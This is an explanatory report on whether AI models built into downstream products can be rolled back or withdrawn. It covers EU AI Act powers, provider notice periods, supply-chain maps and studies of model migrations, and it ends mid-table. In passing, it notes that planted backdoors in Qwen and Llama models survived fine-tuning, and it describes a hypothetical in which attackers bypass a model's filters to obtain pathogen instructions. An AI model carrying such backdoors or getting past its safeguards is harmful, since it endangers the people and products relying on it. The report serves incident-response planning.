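# Feasibility of rolling back AI models integrated into downstream products

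## What rolling back a model involves

Many software products run on an AI model that another company trained. A large general-purpose model, called a foundation model, can support many products at once, so a fault in the model affects them all. The model's developer or a government may then want to withdraw the model or restore an earlier version.

A typical downstream product is a retailer's support chatbot that sends shoppers' questions through an API (a programming interface) to a hosted model. A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider, the company that serves it to customers. The retailer is a downstream firm because it builds on someone else's model. Suppose the provider releases a new version and the chatbot starts promising refunds that the retailer does not give. If the provider restores the previous version, that is a rollback. If it ends access to the faulty version, with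 or without a replacement, that is a withdrawal. A retirement is a more routine shutdown that the provider plans and announces in advance. The announcement is the deprecation, and the time between it and the shutdown is the notice period.

After a rollback, the retailer's chatbot behaves as it did last month. If the model is instead withdrawn without a replacement, the chatbot returns errors until somebody migrates it to another model, which may well be a later one that the retailer has never tested.

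EU law uses some of the same words more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain off the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return, disable or take out of service a system that deployers, the organisations using it, already have. Both definitions cover AI systems such as the chatbot, but neither mentions the model inside. Yet the Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, so it is somewhat unclear what recalling a model would involve.

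These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes talks with providers as its first tool and the formal powers as a fallback. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that doesn't comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also sets out a faster procedure, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. These measures apply to the model's provider, so their effect on the chatbot depends on what the provider still controls.

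### Routes into a product and the control left in each

The retailer in the example calls the provider directly, and this route gives the provider the most control. Every question passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can slow, filter or refuse it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests for a retired Claude model fail with a "not found" error. But OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its public shutdown date.

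A firm can also rent the model from a cloud company, in which case the model's retirement date can depend on who operates the platform. Anthropic's retirement dates cover the platforms it operates itself, including Microsoft Foundry and one of two Claude offerings on Google Cloud. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and the Google-managed offering set their own schedules. Anthropic therefore tells cloud customers to check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an e-mail. A developer that wants to pull a model quickly from a partner's platform needs the partner to act. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, urges developers to arrange this in advance, especially with partners that hold the model's weights (its trained parameters).

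The retailer may have bought its chatbot ready-made and never dealt with a model company. In that case, the seller decides which model the chatbot uses. For example, GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) reports that GitHub dropped GPT-4.1 from Copilot, its coding assistant, in June 2026. OpenAI will still serve that model through its own API until 14 January 2027. Copilot customers did not have to do anything to remove the old model, though some administrators may have had to enable the new one. Make, a platform for building automated workflows, told its customers to replace the model themselves. Its *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. A model developer can cut off an intermediary such as GitHub or Make, and therefore everyone who uses the model through it, but it cannot choose the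 replacement and may not know who those users are. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the users of downstream applications are harder to identify than a developer's own paying customers.

Some firms create a fine-tuned derivative of a hosted model by training it further on their own data, such as old support conversations. As long as the derivative stays on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it down. OpenAI retires tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models, and its *Deprecations* sets 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, among others. Changing the model name in the customer's code does not restore the tuning, because the recommended replacement is an untuned base model. Kim (2026) observes in *When the Model Retires*, a study of how applications cope with retirements, that a new base model makes the old tuning useless.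 The firm would have to tune again, but even active customers of OpenAI's self-serve service lose the ability to start new tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 and its tuned versions go offline.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. If the retailer does so on its own machines, its requests never reach the developer. The developer can take down the download page, change the licence for future releases and ask existing users to stop, but it cannot disable copies that have already been downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework for this reason and call restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". If the AI Act's definitions are applied to models, the developer can still withdraw an open-weight model by ending its own supply, but has no technical means of recalling it. A public appeal to delete copies might still count as a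 recall, because the definition covers measures that aim at the result, even if they don't achieve it.

### Aliases and pinned snapshots

Even on the direct route, whether a rollback reaches the chatbot depends on the model name in the retailer's code. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different version at any time. Others refer to pinned snapshots, dated versions that a customer specifies so that behaviour stays the same. In OpenAI's catalogue, `gpt-4-turbo-preview` was an alias for the snapshot `gpt-4-0125-preview`.

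Suppose the retailer uses an alias that currently points to a snapshot from March. When a shopper asks a question, the provider's system looks up the alias, and the March snapshot generates the answer. Then the provider learns that the March snapshot is faulty and points the alias back to the January snapshot. From the next request on, the retailer and every other customer who uses the alias get the January version without having to edit anything. But the provider can move the alias forward just as easily, which may well be how the March version got into the chatbot in the first place, without the retailer having tested it or even heard of it.

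A retailer that had pinned the January snapshot would have avoided the fault. Moving the alias does not help a retailer that pinned the March snapshot, because its requests name that version directly. Its chatbot will keep promising refunds until the retailer changes its code or the provider shuts the snapshot down, which would also stop the chatbot from working. Pinning is only a temporary protection, because while a firm can keep an old copy of a software library indefinitely, nobody can do that with a hosted model after its retirement, as Kim notes.

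An undated name helps the retailer only if the provider points it at a model that still works, which doesn't always happen. When Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027, the undated name `claude-opus-4-5` will stop working along with the dated one, because both refer to the same model. OpenAI's `gpt-4-turbo-preview` likewise went offline with its snapshot in March 2026.

### Notice periods

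Retirement policies set out how much time customers can normally count on before a model is withdrawn. Cloud companies add their own schedules. Microsoft's *Model retirements* fixes an end date when a model launches, while DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that resells other developers' models, gives much shorter warning. According to Kim, Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models.

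| Who sets the schedule | Models | What customers can count on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | At least 6 months' notice |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months' notice |
| OpenAI | Previews | Much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | At least 60 days' notice |
| Google, according to Kim | Previews | At least 2 weeks' notice |
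| Microsoft | Generally available | Retirement 18 months after launch; existing customers only from month 12 |
| DigitalOcean | Resold models | 14 days' notice, adjustable to the developer's own dates |

Actual notice can be shorter than these figures. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Both models appear to be generally available under OpenAI's own categories, and OpenAI cites no safety or compliance reason for the short notice in its list. Anthropic keeps to its minimum notice period but rarely gives much more. For example, it announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 exactly 60 days ahead. Kim finds that short notice is associated with many more applications migrating after the shutdown date.

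A long notice period protects customers when a model is sound but is unsuitable when the model is dangerous, and most providers have kept a way to avoid it. OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, in which case it promises as much notice as is reasonably possible. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency with shortened notice. Anthropic states no such exception to its 60 days' notice, but its promise covers only retirements, not suspensions such as that of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

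### Measures short of shutdown

A provider that controls access has more choices than leaving a model on or turning it off. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sort the options into five groups that run roughly from mild to drastic:

1. Restrictions on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.
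2. Limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour, on end users or on the number of applications that run on the model.
3. Restrictions on capability. The developer can filter outputs, shorten the text that the model can take into account at once, or stop customers from fine-tuning it.
4. Restrictions on use, for example a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other tools.
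5. Shutdown, from removing the model from the market to powering off its servers or destroying it, possibly with a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

Developers can combine these. For the retailer, an output filter that catches refund promises might be enough, without any change to the model version. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a company finds political operatives using agents built on its model to run a destabilisation campaign. It brings back an hourly limit on prompts but exempts emergency services and energy firms it had already approved. In another, attackers learn to get past a model's filters and extract instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The company considers keeping approved customers online, but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts and removes the model for everybody. It then helps customers move to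 less capable systems or human staff, starting with safety-critical ones.

Downstream dependence causes the most trouble in the second scenario. A shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications and drive them to competitors, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cost lives. They expect the problem to grow as more firms adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses. In their two real examples, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many products depended on either. A company may hesitate much longer to pull a model that thousands of products use. They recommend that developers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance, and that contracts state that the developer may restrict or shut down the model. This advice is sensible, but it dates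 from 2023 and rests on hypothetical cases and analogies with cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how a large shutdown would go.

### What there has to be to go back to

O'Brien and colleagues discuss rollback under full market removal, not as a separate entry among the five groups. They say a developer may also have to pull earlier versions if it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem. Rollback therefore requires an earlier version that is running as a service, is safe enough, and has enough computing capacity for the traffic that returns to it.

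Whether an earlier version is still running varies a good deal from model to model. If Claude Opus 5.5 turned out to be faulty in early December 2026, Anthropic could move customers to any of four earlier Opus models that it lists as active, or to a fifth until 22 January 2027. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, has only one predecessor still in service. Anthropic had guaranteed that predecessor only until 15 October 2026, so the company could now announce the model's retirement at any time.

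A retired model can be brought back if its developer has kept the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. But a model can't be used until its weights are loaded onto servers, and that capacity may not be available. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. In an emergency, withdrawing the faulty model would free its servers, which should help if the older model runs on the same equipment at a similar cost.

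Companies sometimes bring a model back. OpenAI (2026) reports that it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time and preferred the older model. OpenAI was responding to a complaint about taste and habit, and GPT-4o was still available through the API long afterwards, so the episode provides little evidence about reviving a model that has gone offline everywhere.

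Safety is the harder condition to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they retire old models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones. If so, a rollback returns customers to a version with weaker safeguards. The older model may also have the same fault, particularly if the fault comes from training data or methods that both versions share. In the pathogen scenario, the company and its regulators have to discuss whether other models on the market are vulnerable to the same attack. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commit to offering a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and this commitment also applies to older models.

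For a rollback to work for the retailer, its chatbot must still work with the older version. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before a switch and compare the answers, speed and cost. A customer can do that during a six-month notice period. If the provider moves an alias overnight, the retailer first sees how the chatbot performs when shoppers use it the next morning.

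## What supply-chain maps and market reviews show about dependence

A provider or regulator about to withdraw a model would want a list of the products that will stop working. The provider's billing records contain only part of that list, because they leave out firms that bought a ready-made product, and outsiders normally can't see them. Researchers have therefore tried to reconstruct the list from public information. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has asked companies how they obtain models and how easily they could switch to others.

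### Ecosystem Graphs

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a map of this kind in March 2023. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, the post introducing the map, Bommasani, Liao and Liang listed questions they wanted it to answer, including which products would suffer if OpenAI's API went down.

The map shows assets, which are datasets, models and applications, and the dependencies between them. Each dependency is an arrow from one asset to another that needs it. For example, one arrow runs from LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and another runs from Stable Diffusion to the image-editing tool Reimagine. Each asset also has a card with details such as its licence and whether its developer can monitor how others use it.

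The Stanford team collects most of the data by hand, going through new research papers every day and following developers' blogs, social media accounts and press coverage. Someone records each new asset's known dependencies with a public source, and a maintainer checks the entry before it goes online. Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models, alone held more than 150,000 models, so the team picks those that are prominent, influential or typical of a wider group.

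*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) listed 262 assets from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them, as of 16 March 2023. A later version (2024) lists 568 assets from 117 organisations. Models nearly tripled, from 128 to 359, but applications rose only from 70 to 97. Companies surely launched far more than 27 products on foundation models in that time, so coverage was thinnest among the products that withdrawing a model would affect. In 2024 the team still updated the graph every week and planned to continue, but expected its efforts to fall increasingly short. More than 50 assets had been released in a single week that May. A count from 2024 is also too old to describe the products of late 2026.

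Such a graph can show a regulator which products a model's withdrawal would reach, but not how much each product depends on the model. Suppose it contains the GPT-4 API, Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant in Microsoft's office programs) and Microsoft Word, with arrows from the API to Copilot and from Copilot to Word. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4, the arrows show that the withdrawal reaches Word. But people could still type and print without a language model, and would lose only the assistant. They might not even lose that if Microsoft moved Copilot to another model. The graph uses the same arrow for a product that can't run without the model and for one that uses it only for an optional feature. It also combines all members of a model family into one asset, so a rollback from one version of GPT-4 to an earlier one would not change the graph.

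Some assets, called hubs, have unusually many connections. The launch post names four: the training datasets The Pile and P3, Google's model PaLM, and the ChatGPT API. A regulator can expect the effects of withdrawing a hub to spread widely, but the list of products that depend on it is probably incomplete. The team can trace and record what a new asset depends on at launch, but a model such as ChatGPT keeps gaining dependent products long after the team has written its entry.

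Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the car industry, where the US safety regulator can trace a defect in several makers' cars to a part they share. US recalls have covered more than 390 million cars since 1966. They found no similar body for foundation models in 2024, and doubted that news of a faulty dataset or model would reach the firms that had built on it. The European Commission can now request that a model be recalled, but someone still has to identify who uses it.

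### Private contracts

Companies often advertise that a product uses generative AI, or OpenAI's models, without naming the model. Bommasani and colleagues call such gaps the "dark matter" of the supply chain, meaning assets or links that must exist but that nobody has disclosed. A retailer has little reason to announce who supplies its chatbot, and a firm that signs up for an API online doesn't issue a press release.

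Automation finds many more links but doesn't solve this problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searches Google month by month for news about 36 model providers, then uses a language model to extract relationships between organisations. It identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. The team tried to check 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one error, and could not check the other four because, for example, the page was gone.

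The data reveal some indirect routes. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears as a user of OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. However, about 80% of the relationships, counted month by month, appear in only one document, so a dependency can be missed if that document is paywalled. Cen and colleagues say that public documents omit private deals. Each relationship's status is also only as current as its source document, so a supply deal from 2023 may have ended since.

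The map shows which organisations supply each other but not which ones use a given model, which makes a withdrawal even harder to plan. Following supply relationships two steps down from Anthropic leads to 924 organisations, and from OpenAI to 852, but many of these may never use a Claude or GPT model. If Anthropic supplies Claude to Amazon and Amazon rents ordinary servers to a bank, the bank is two steps from Anthropic but would not notice if Claude disappeared.

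Program code provides more precise evidence. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang et al. (2026) search the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that use Hugging Face's software libraries. They match the commands in each project to particular models, then trace those models' base models and training data. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) maps which software packages import which others. It keeps every version separate, which a map for planning rollbacks would also have to do, but it covers packages, not models. Both methods require access to the code, and researchers usually can't see the code of a retailer's chatbot.

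### What firms told the CMA about switching

A regulator can ask about arrangements that the press never reports. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) draws on evidence from more than 70 organisations and individuals, including model developers, businesses that use models, consumer and industry groups, and academics. It also uses public sources such as Stanford's graph. The report describes four ways a firm can obtain a model and cites Boston Consulting Group cost estimates from March 2023.

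| Route | Firms the CMA names | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model in-house | Bloomberg, Pfizer, Adobe | $50–90 million or more for a cutting-edge model |
| Fine-tune another company's model on the firm's own data | None | $1–10 million or more |
| Buy API access | Duolingo, Shutterstock, Expedia | $10,000–100,000 to adapt the model to a related task |
| Offer a plug-in that connects the firm's service to a chatbot | Klarna, Expedia, OpenTable | Not given |

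Firms told the CMA that switching between providers was relatively easy, whichever route they used. They could try models before committing to one, and firms with plug-ins could offer them on several chatbots at once. Fine-tuning was less convenient. The CMA heard that a firm has to bear the same technical costs again to keep up with newer versions of the base model.

These answers are imperfect evidence about withdrawals. The CMA was studying competition, so it asked whether customers could leave a supplier and did not measure how long switching took or how many firms had done it. Rates of switching come from later studies of retirements. Many of the products were also only months old in 2023. A firm that has just compared three models can easily pick another, but it may find switching much harder after a year of adjusting its instructions to one model. A firm that switches by choice can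 also keep the old model running until the new one works.

The CMA was unsure whether switching would stay easy. It said this would depend partly on whether firms could move their data between providers and whether smaller models could compete with the largest ones. If a few very capable models came to serve most purposes, customers would have fewer alternatives. A provider might also restrict access to its model to favour its own products. Microsoft, for instance, hosted an Adobe plug-in in its Bing chatbot while competing with Adobe in office software.

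By April 2024 the CMA had become more worried. Its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) describes a few large technology firms with a growing presence at every stage, from computing power to finished products, and warns of over-dependence on them in sectors such as finance, healthcare and defence. The number of known models had also risen to more than 330 by Stanford's count, over 120 of them new since September 2023. Customers therefore had more models to choose from, but the same cloud company might back several of them.

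The update also notes that developers were making small models that run on laptops and other devices without the cloud, which puts them beyond a provider's control.

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, a decision included in Cen and colleagues' data. The designation covers Google's AI search features and lets the CMA consider stricter rules, but it does not address how easily a downstream firm can replace a model.

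### Fine-tuned and merged models

Providers of hosted models have records of their customers, but open-weight models spread from one developer to the next without any contract. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links each fine-tuned model to its parent, producing family trees that vary widely in size and shape. The descriptions developers publish with their models tend to get shorter from parent to child, and more of the text comes from templates or automatic generators.

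That is a problem for anyone tracing a fault, because lineage research often relies on these descriptions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instructed its annotators to look for the base model in the description, the repository or the accompanying paper. If a developer doesn't name the base model in any of them, annotators can mistake the derivative for an original model.

Once someone has found the derivatives, the effect of withdrawing the base model depends on how their developers made them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several methods:

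- Full fine-tuning can change every parameter and produces a complete new model, which runs without the original file.
- An adapter is a small add-on that a developer trains while leaving the base model unchanged. It needs the exact version of the base model that it was trained with, and its behaviour on any other version is unpredictable.
- Merging combines the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them, and the result inherits from each.

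Withdrawing the base model therefore disrupts adapters most, though even these keep working for anyone who has saved a copy of the right version. A fully fine-tuned or merged model keeps working without the base model, but it can retain the original's faults. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and adjusts them to new data, so if those data have nothing to do with a fault, the training is unlikely to remove it. Researchers have planted backdoors, hidden triggers for harmful behaviour, in Qwen and Llama models and found that they survived fine-tuning. Deleting the base model afterwards does not change its derivatives, so somebody would have to repair or retrain each one separately. The same is true after a developer withdraws an open-weight model from public download.

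### Distillation

Developers can also pass on a model's behaviour without sharing its weights. In distillation, they train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, so a student does not count as a derivative of its teacher. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B belongs to the Qwen family by this definition, although its developers trained it on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

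Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) also record these connections in *Model Maps*. They manually reviewed technical reports and other publications for 15 model families and noted 13 kinds of dependency, including distillation, generating training data with a model and filtering data with a model. They found 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 datasets, models and other sources, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. A second researcher rechecked 285 entries and agreed almost perfectly with the original classifications.

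Their distinction between static and dynamic dependencies is particularly useful for understanding withdrawals. A dependency is static if developers use the source once, for example to write training data, and dynamic if the finished system keeps using it. Withdrawing a model breaks only the dynamic dependencies. When OpenAI removes GPT-4o from its API, products that send it requests will stop working, but models already trained on its answers will be unaffected. Dynamic dependencies are also harder to find in the documents. Only four of the 15 maps include a second model that assists the main one in use or checks its answers.

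Developers may not know which other models have influenced their own. Ai2, a research institute, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly for its open model OLMo 3 because of Llama's licence, but Hong and colleagues traced some of OLMo 3's training prompts to a dataset that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude 4 repeated claims that Claude 3 had made up, and found that the company had accidentally collected Claude 3's outputs from the web as training data. Withdrawing Claude 3 at that point would not have corrected Claude 4.

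A teacher model's influence can also outlast later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) measures how much a model's answers resemble a suspected teacher's, compared with those of the base model before distillation. The test covered two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and twelve that other developers had made by training those two further. The answers of all fourteen still resembled R1's on both sets of questions. This suggests that investigators could identify some undisclosed students by testing them, though a similar style of answering doesn't prove that a particular fault has survived.

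The maps are limited by what developers disclose. Hong and colleagues recorded 681 items for OLMo 3, whose developers publish their data, and only 38 for GPT-4. Every map except the one for Alpaca, an early Stanford model, contains unnamed sources. Each map also traces a finished model back to its sources and leaves out the products built on it. To find everything that learned from a withdrawn model, an investigator would have to search the maps of all later models, and most models don't have one.

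### Concentration and the time a replacement takes

Incomplete data can still show how much depends on a few suppliers. In the part of Cen and colleagues' data that concerns AI models, a tenth of the 1,204 companies account for about 85% of the documented relationships. OpenAI has ties to 213 organisations outside its own cluster of closely connected partners, more than any other company. A sudden withdrawal by OpenAI would probably affect more than one industry or region. The exact figures are less certain, because searching for 36 providers by name makes those providers look central, while counting relationships instead of revenue probably understates concentration.

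None of these maps show how long it takes to replace a model. Two retailers that depend on the same model may look identical on a graph, even if one could switch in an afternoon and the other might need weeks. The first keeps the model's name in a single setting and has a set of test questions ready, while the second has written hundreds of instructions to suit the model's behavior. Neither can tell from the graph which of its chatbot's answers would go wrong after a switch. To measure that, researchers have to examine the applications before and after a model disappears.

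## What studies of model retirements and migrations found

Kim looked for this evidence in public code on GitHub, where developers save changes as commits, each with a short message describing what they did. Kim searched for commits from 2024 to September 2026 whose messages named a retired model alongside words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 3,933 cases the shutdown date had already passed, so Kim could see whether the developer had acted before or after it.

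A keyword search like this picks up many irrelevant commits. Two coders independently read a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Others updated a list of models or moved an application to the model in question instead of away from it. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so Kim reweighted the results. This raised the estimated share of migrations after the shutdown date from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

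### Late migrations and broken products

Only 9% of late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Some developers learned of the retirement from an error message, because the provider's warning e-mail goes to whoever created the account, who may have been a contractor.

Others got no error message because the application had hidden the failure, which happened in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). Developers often write code that catches errors so that a program doesn't crash. When the model became unavailable, this code returned an apology, an empty result or canned demo text. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A retailer's chatbot could fail in the same way, apologising to every shopper for weeks while the company's monitoring showed nothing wrong.

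But the 82% is a share of migrations, and it doesn't mean that 82% of applications broke. The coders classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some of these applications had probably stopped using the model long before anyone cleaned up the code. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that roughly a third of all migrations repaired something that had already failed, though the coders' sample isn't representative because it took equal numbers from each provider.

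Other gaps in the data probably make the problem look smaller than it is. The search missed developers who switched models without naming the old one, as well as abandoned projects that were never fixed. It also covered only open-source code, so it would not include a commercial chatbot like the retailer's. A firm with paying customers may well react faster, but Kim found no sign that popular projects did. After excluding projects that mainly list or route models, 82% of migrations were late in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), the same as in projects with none. In the 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, migrations were late as often in later retirements as in the first (73%), although the typical delay fell from 45 days to 22.

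### How much difference notice makes

Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and 89% of migrations away from them were late. The share was 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, in August 2026. For that retirement, 13–14% of migrations were late, the lowest share for any single retirement.

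Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a late migration to the natural logarithm of the notice period. The weighted coefficient is −1.36. If the notice period becomes *r* times as long, the odds are therefore multiplied by *r* to the power of −1.36, so doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 61%. Starting from 89% late at 60 days, the calculation runs as follows:

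| Notice | Compared with 60 days | Odds of a late migration | Predicted late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | – | 0.89 / 0.11 = 8.1 | 89% (starting point) |
| 180 days | 3 times as long | 8.1 × 0.22 = 1.8 | 64% |
| 365 days | 6.1 times as long | 8.1 × 0.086 = 0.69 | 41% |

The prediction for a year's notice is well above the 13–14% that Kim observed. The Assistants API may be a special case, because customers had to rewrite code to leave it, which gave them a reason to plan ahead. If it is excluded, the evidence that long notice helps is much weaker. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for a preview of GPT-4 with vision, and 97% of migrations were still late. Among Anthropic's retirements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest notice, 114 days, and the highest share of late migrations, 98%.

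Some of the apparent effect of notice may also come from differences between the two companies' customers, because in the main retirements Kim lists, Anthropic always gave less than four months' notice and OpenAI gave almost six months or more. Longer notice probably helps, but the coefficient is too uncertain to base a retirement plan on.

A firm shutdown date may also matter. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and from February to July developers made 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with no rush around either date. But in the first week after three Anthropic retirements with about 60 days' notice, fixes ran at 25 times their earlier weekly rate.

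These findings can't be extended to an emergency withdrawal. The regression uses the logarithm of the notice period, which is undefined at zero. As the notice period approaches zero, the predicted late share approaches 100%, but this is true by definition because nobody can migrate before a shutdown they haven't heard of. A provider would need to know how long products stay broken, which the regression doesn't measure. Delays after planned retirements are also a poor predictor of this. An emergency would probably get more attention, which should speed up repairs, but there might be no tested replacement, and every customer would need one on the same day.

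### What developers had to change

In 94% of migrations, developers edited the program's source code, which Kim takes as evidence that the model's name was hard-coded. Only 6% changed just configuration files or documentation. About a quarter of migrations involved changing the name in three or more files. The total amount of work depended heavily on the type of application:

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
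|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only (sends the model text and instructions) | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent (lets the model use tools) | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval (looks up documents for the model) | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The figure for fine-tuned applications is based on few cases. In the migrations the coders checked by hand, the medians for the three heavier types were between 224 and 411 added lines, so the order is more reliable than the exact numbers. Line counts also exclude testing time, which may be most of the work when only one line of code changes.

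Only 3% of migrations took place in projects that already had an abstraction layer, software that should make migration easier by letting a developer change the model in one place. Of those migrations, 70% were late, about the same share as in other projects. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but the medians don't clearly show this. Projects that already had a layer added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 for projects without one and 164 for projects that introduced one during the migration. Projects that already had a layer may simply be larger and more complex.

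Few developers switched providers when a model was retired. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second provider. When a provider forces a change, most developers take its recommended successor, even though firms had told the CMA that switching was relatively easy. If a provider had to withdraw a whole family of models, these developers would have to switch providers, which they have little practice in doing.

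### Why a new name may not restore the product

Changing the model name lets the application call a model that exists, but the new model may still reject the request, for example because it doesn't accept the old setting for maximum answer length. These errors are easy to spot. Changes in the answers are harder to notice, because developers write prompts (the instructions sent with each request) by trial and error on a particular model.

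Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how model retirements affected their company, Tursio, whose search tool turns questions in plain English into database queries. Each question triggers 33 model calls on average. Tursio built the tool on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired with a year's notice, and moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired with three months' notice. Tursio's original prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1, the next replacement.

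Those failures would have mattered to customers. The newer models referred to database columns that did not exist, and GPT-4.1 did not sort by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". It followed instructions more literally, so Tursio had to spell out what the old model had inferred. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the next program in the chain could not read. Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 to 100%, but some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. The first migration took a couple of months, but Tursio says it can now do one in a couple of weeks using 110 test questions and a fixed procedure.

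Verint, a company that sells customer-service software, had an easier time with its prompt. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, explain how they replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. They followed six steps:

1. Choose candidates that meet the company's rules on cost, privacy and licensing.
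2. Drop any that can't keep to the required output format.
3. Compare the candidates with the old model on correct answers and on how often they decline to answer.
4. Drop any that are less accurate, slower or much more likely to decline.
5. Check the style of the answers, and adjust the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose a set of models that covers every region and function.

Eleven models passed the first step. The team then ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI because they could not reliably produce XML, the structured format that Verint's software reads. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. To compare accuracy, the team used another model as a grader and had three people mark 146 answers by hand to measure how often the grader was wrong. Qwen3-32B scored about 10 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's own questions (90% interval,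 4 to 16 points). It became the main replacement, but it couldn't process files, so Verint needed a second model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, for that.

Casey and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, and found no clear improvement. This seems to contradict Tursio's experience, but Verint could choose among eleven models and had already discarded those that performed badly with its prompt. A firm that has to accept whatever model is available after a sudden withdrawal can't select a model this way, but it could run most of Verint's procedure in advance and keep a tested substitute ready.

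### Regressions that average scores hide

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested how safe it would be for a firm to skip this work when the new model scores higher on public benchmarks. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions and tasks, running each one 50 times per model. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels to check for false alarms, the method produced almost none.

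| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
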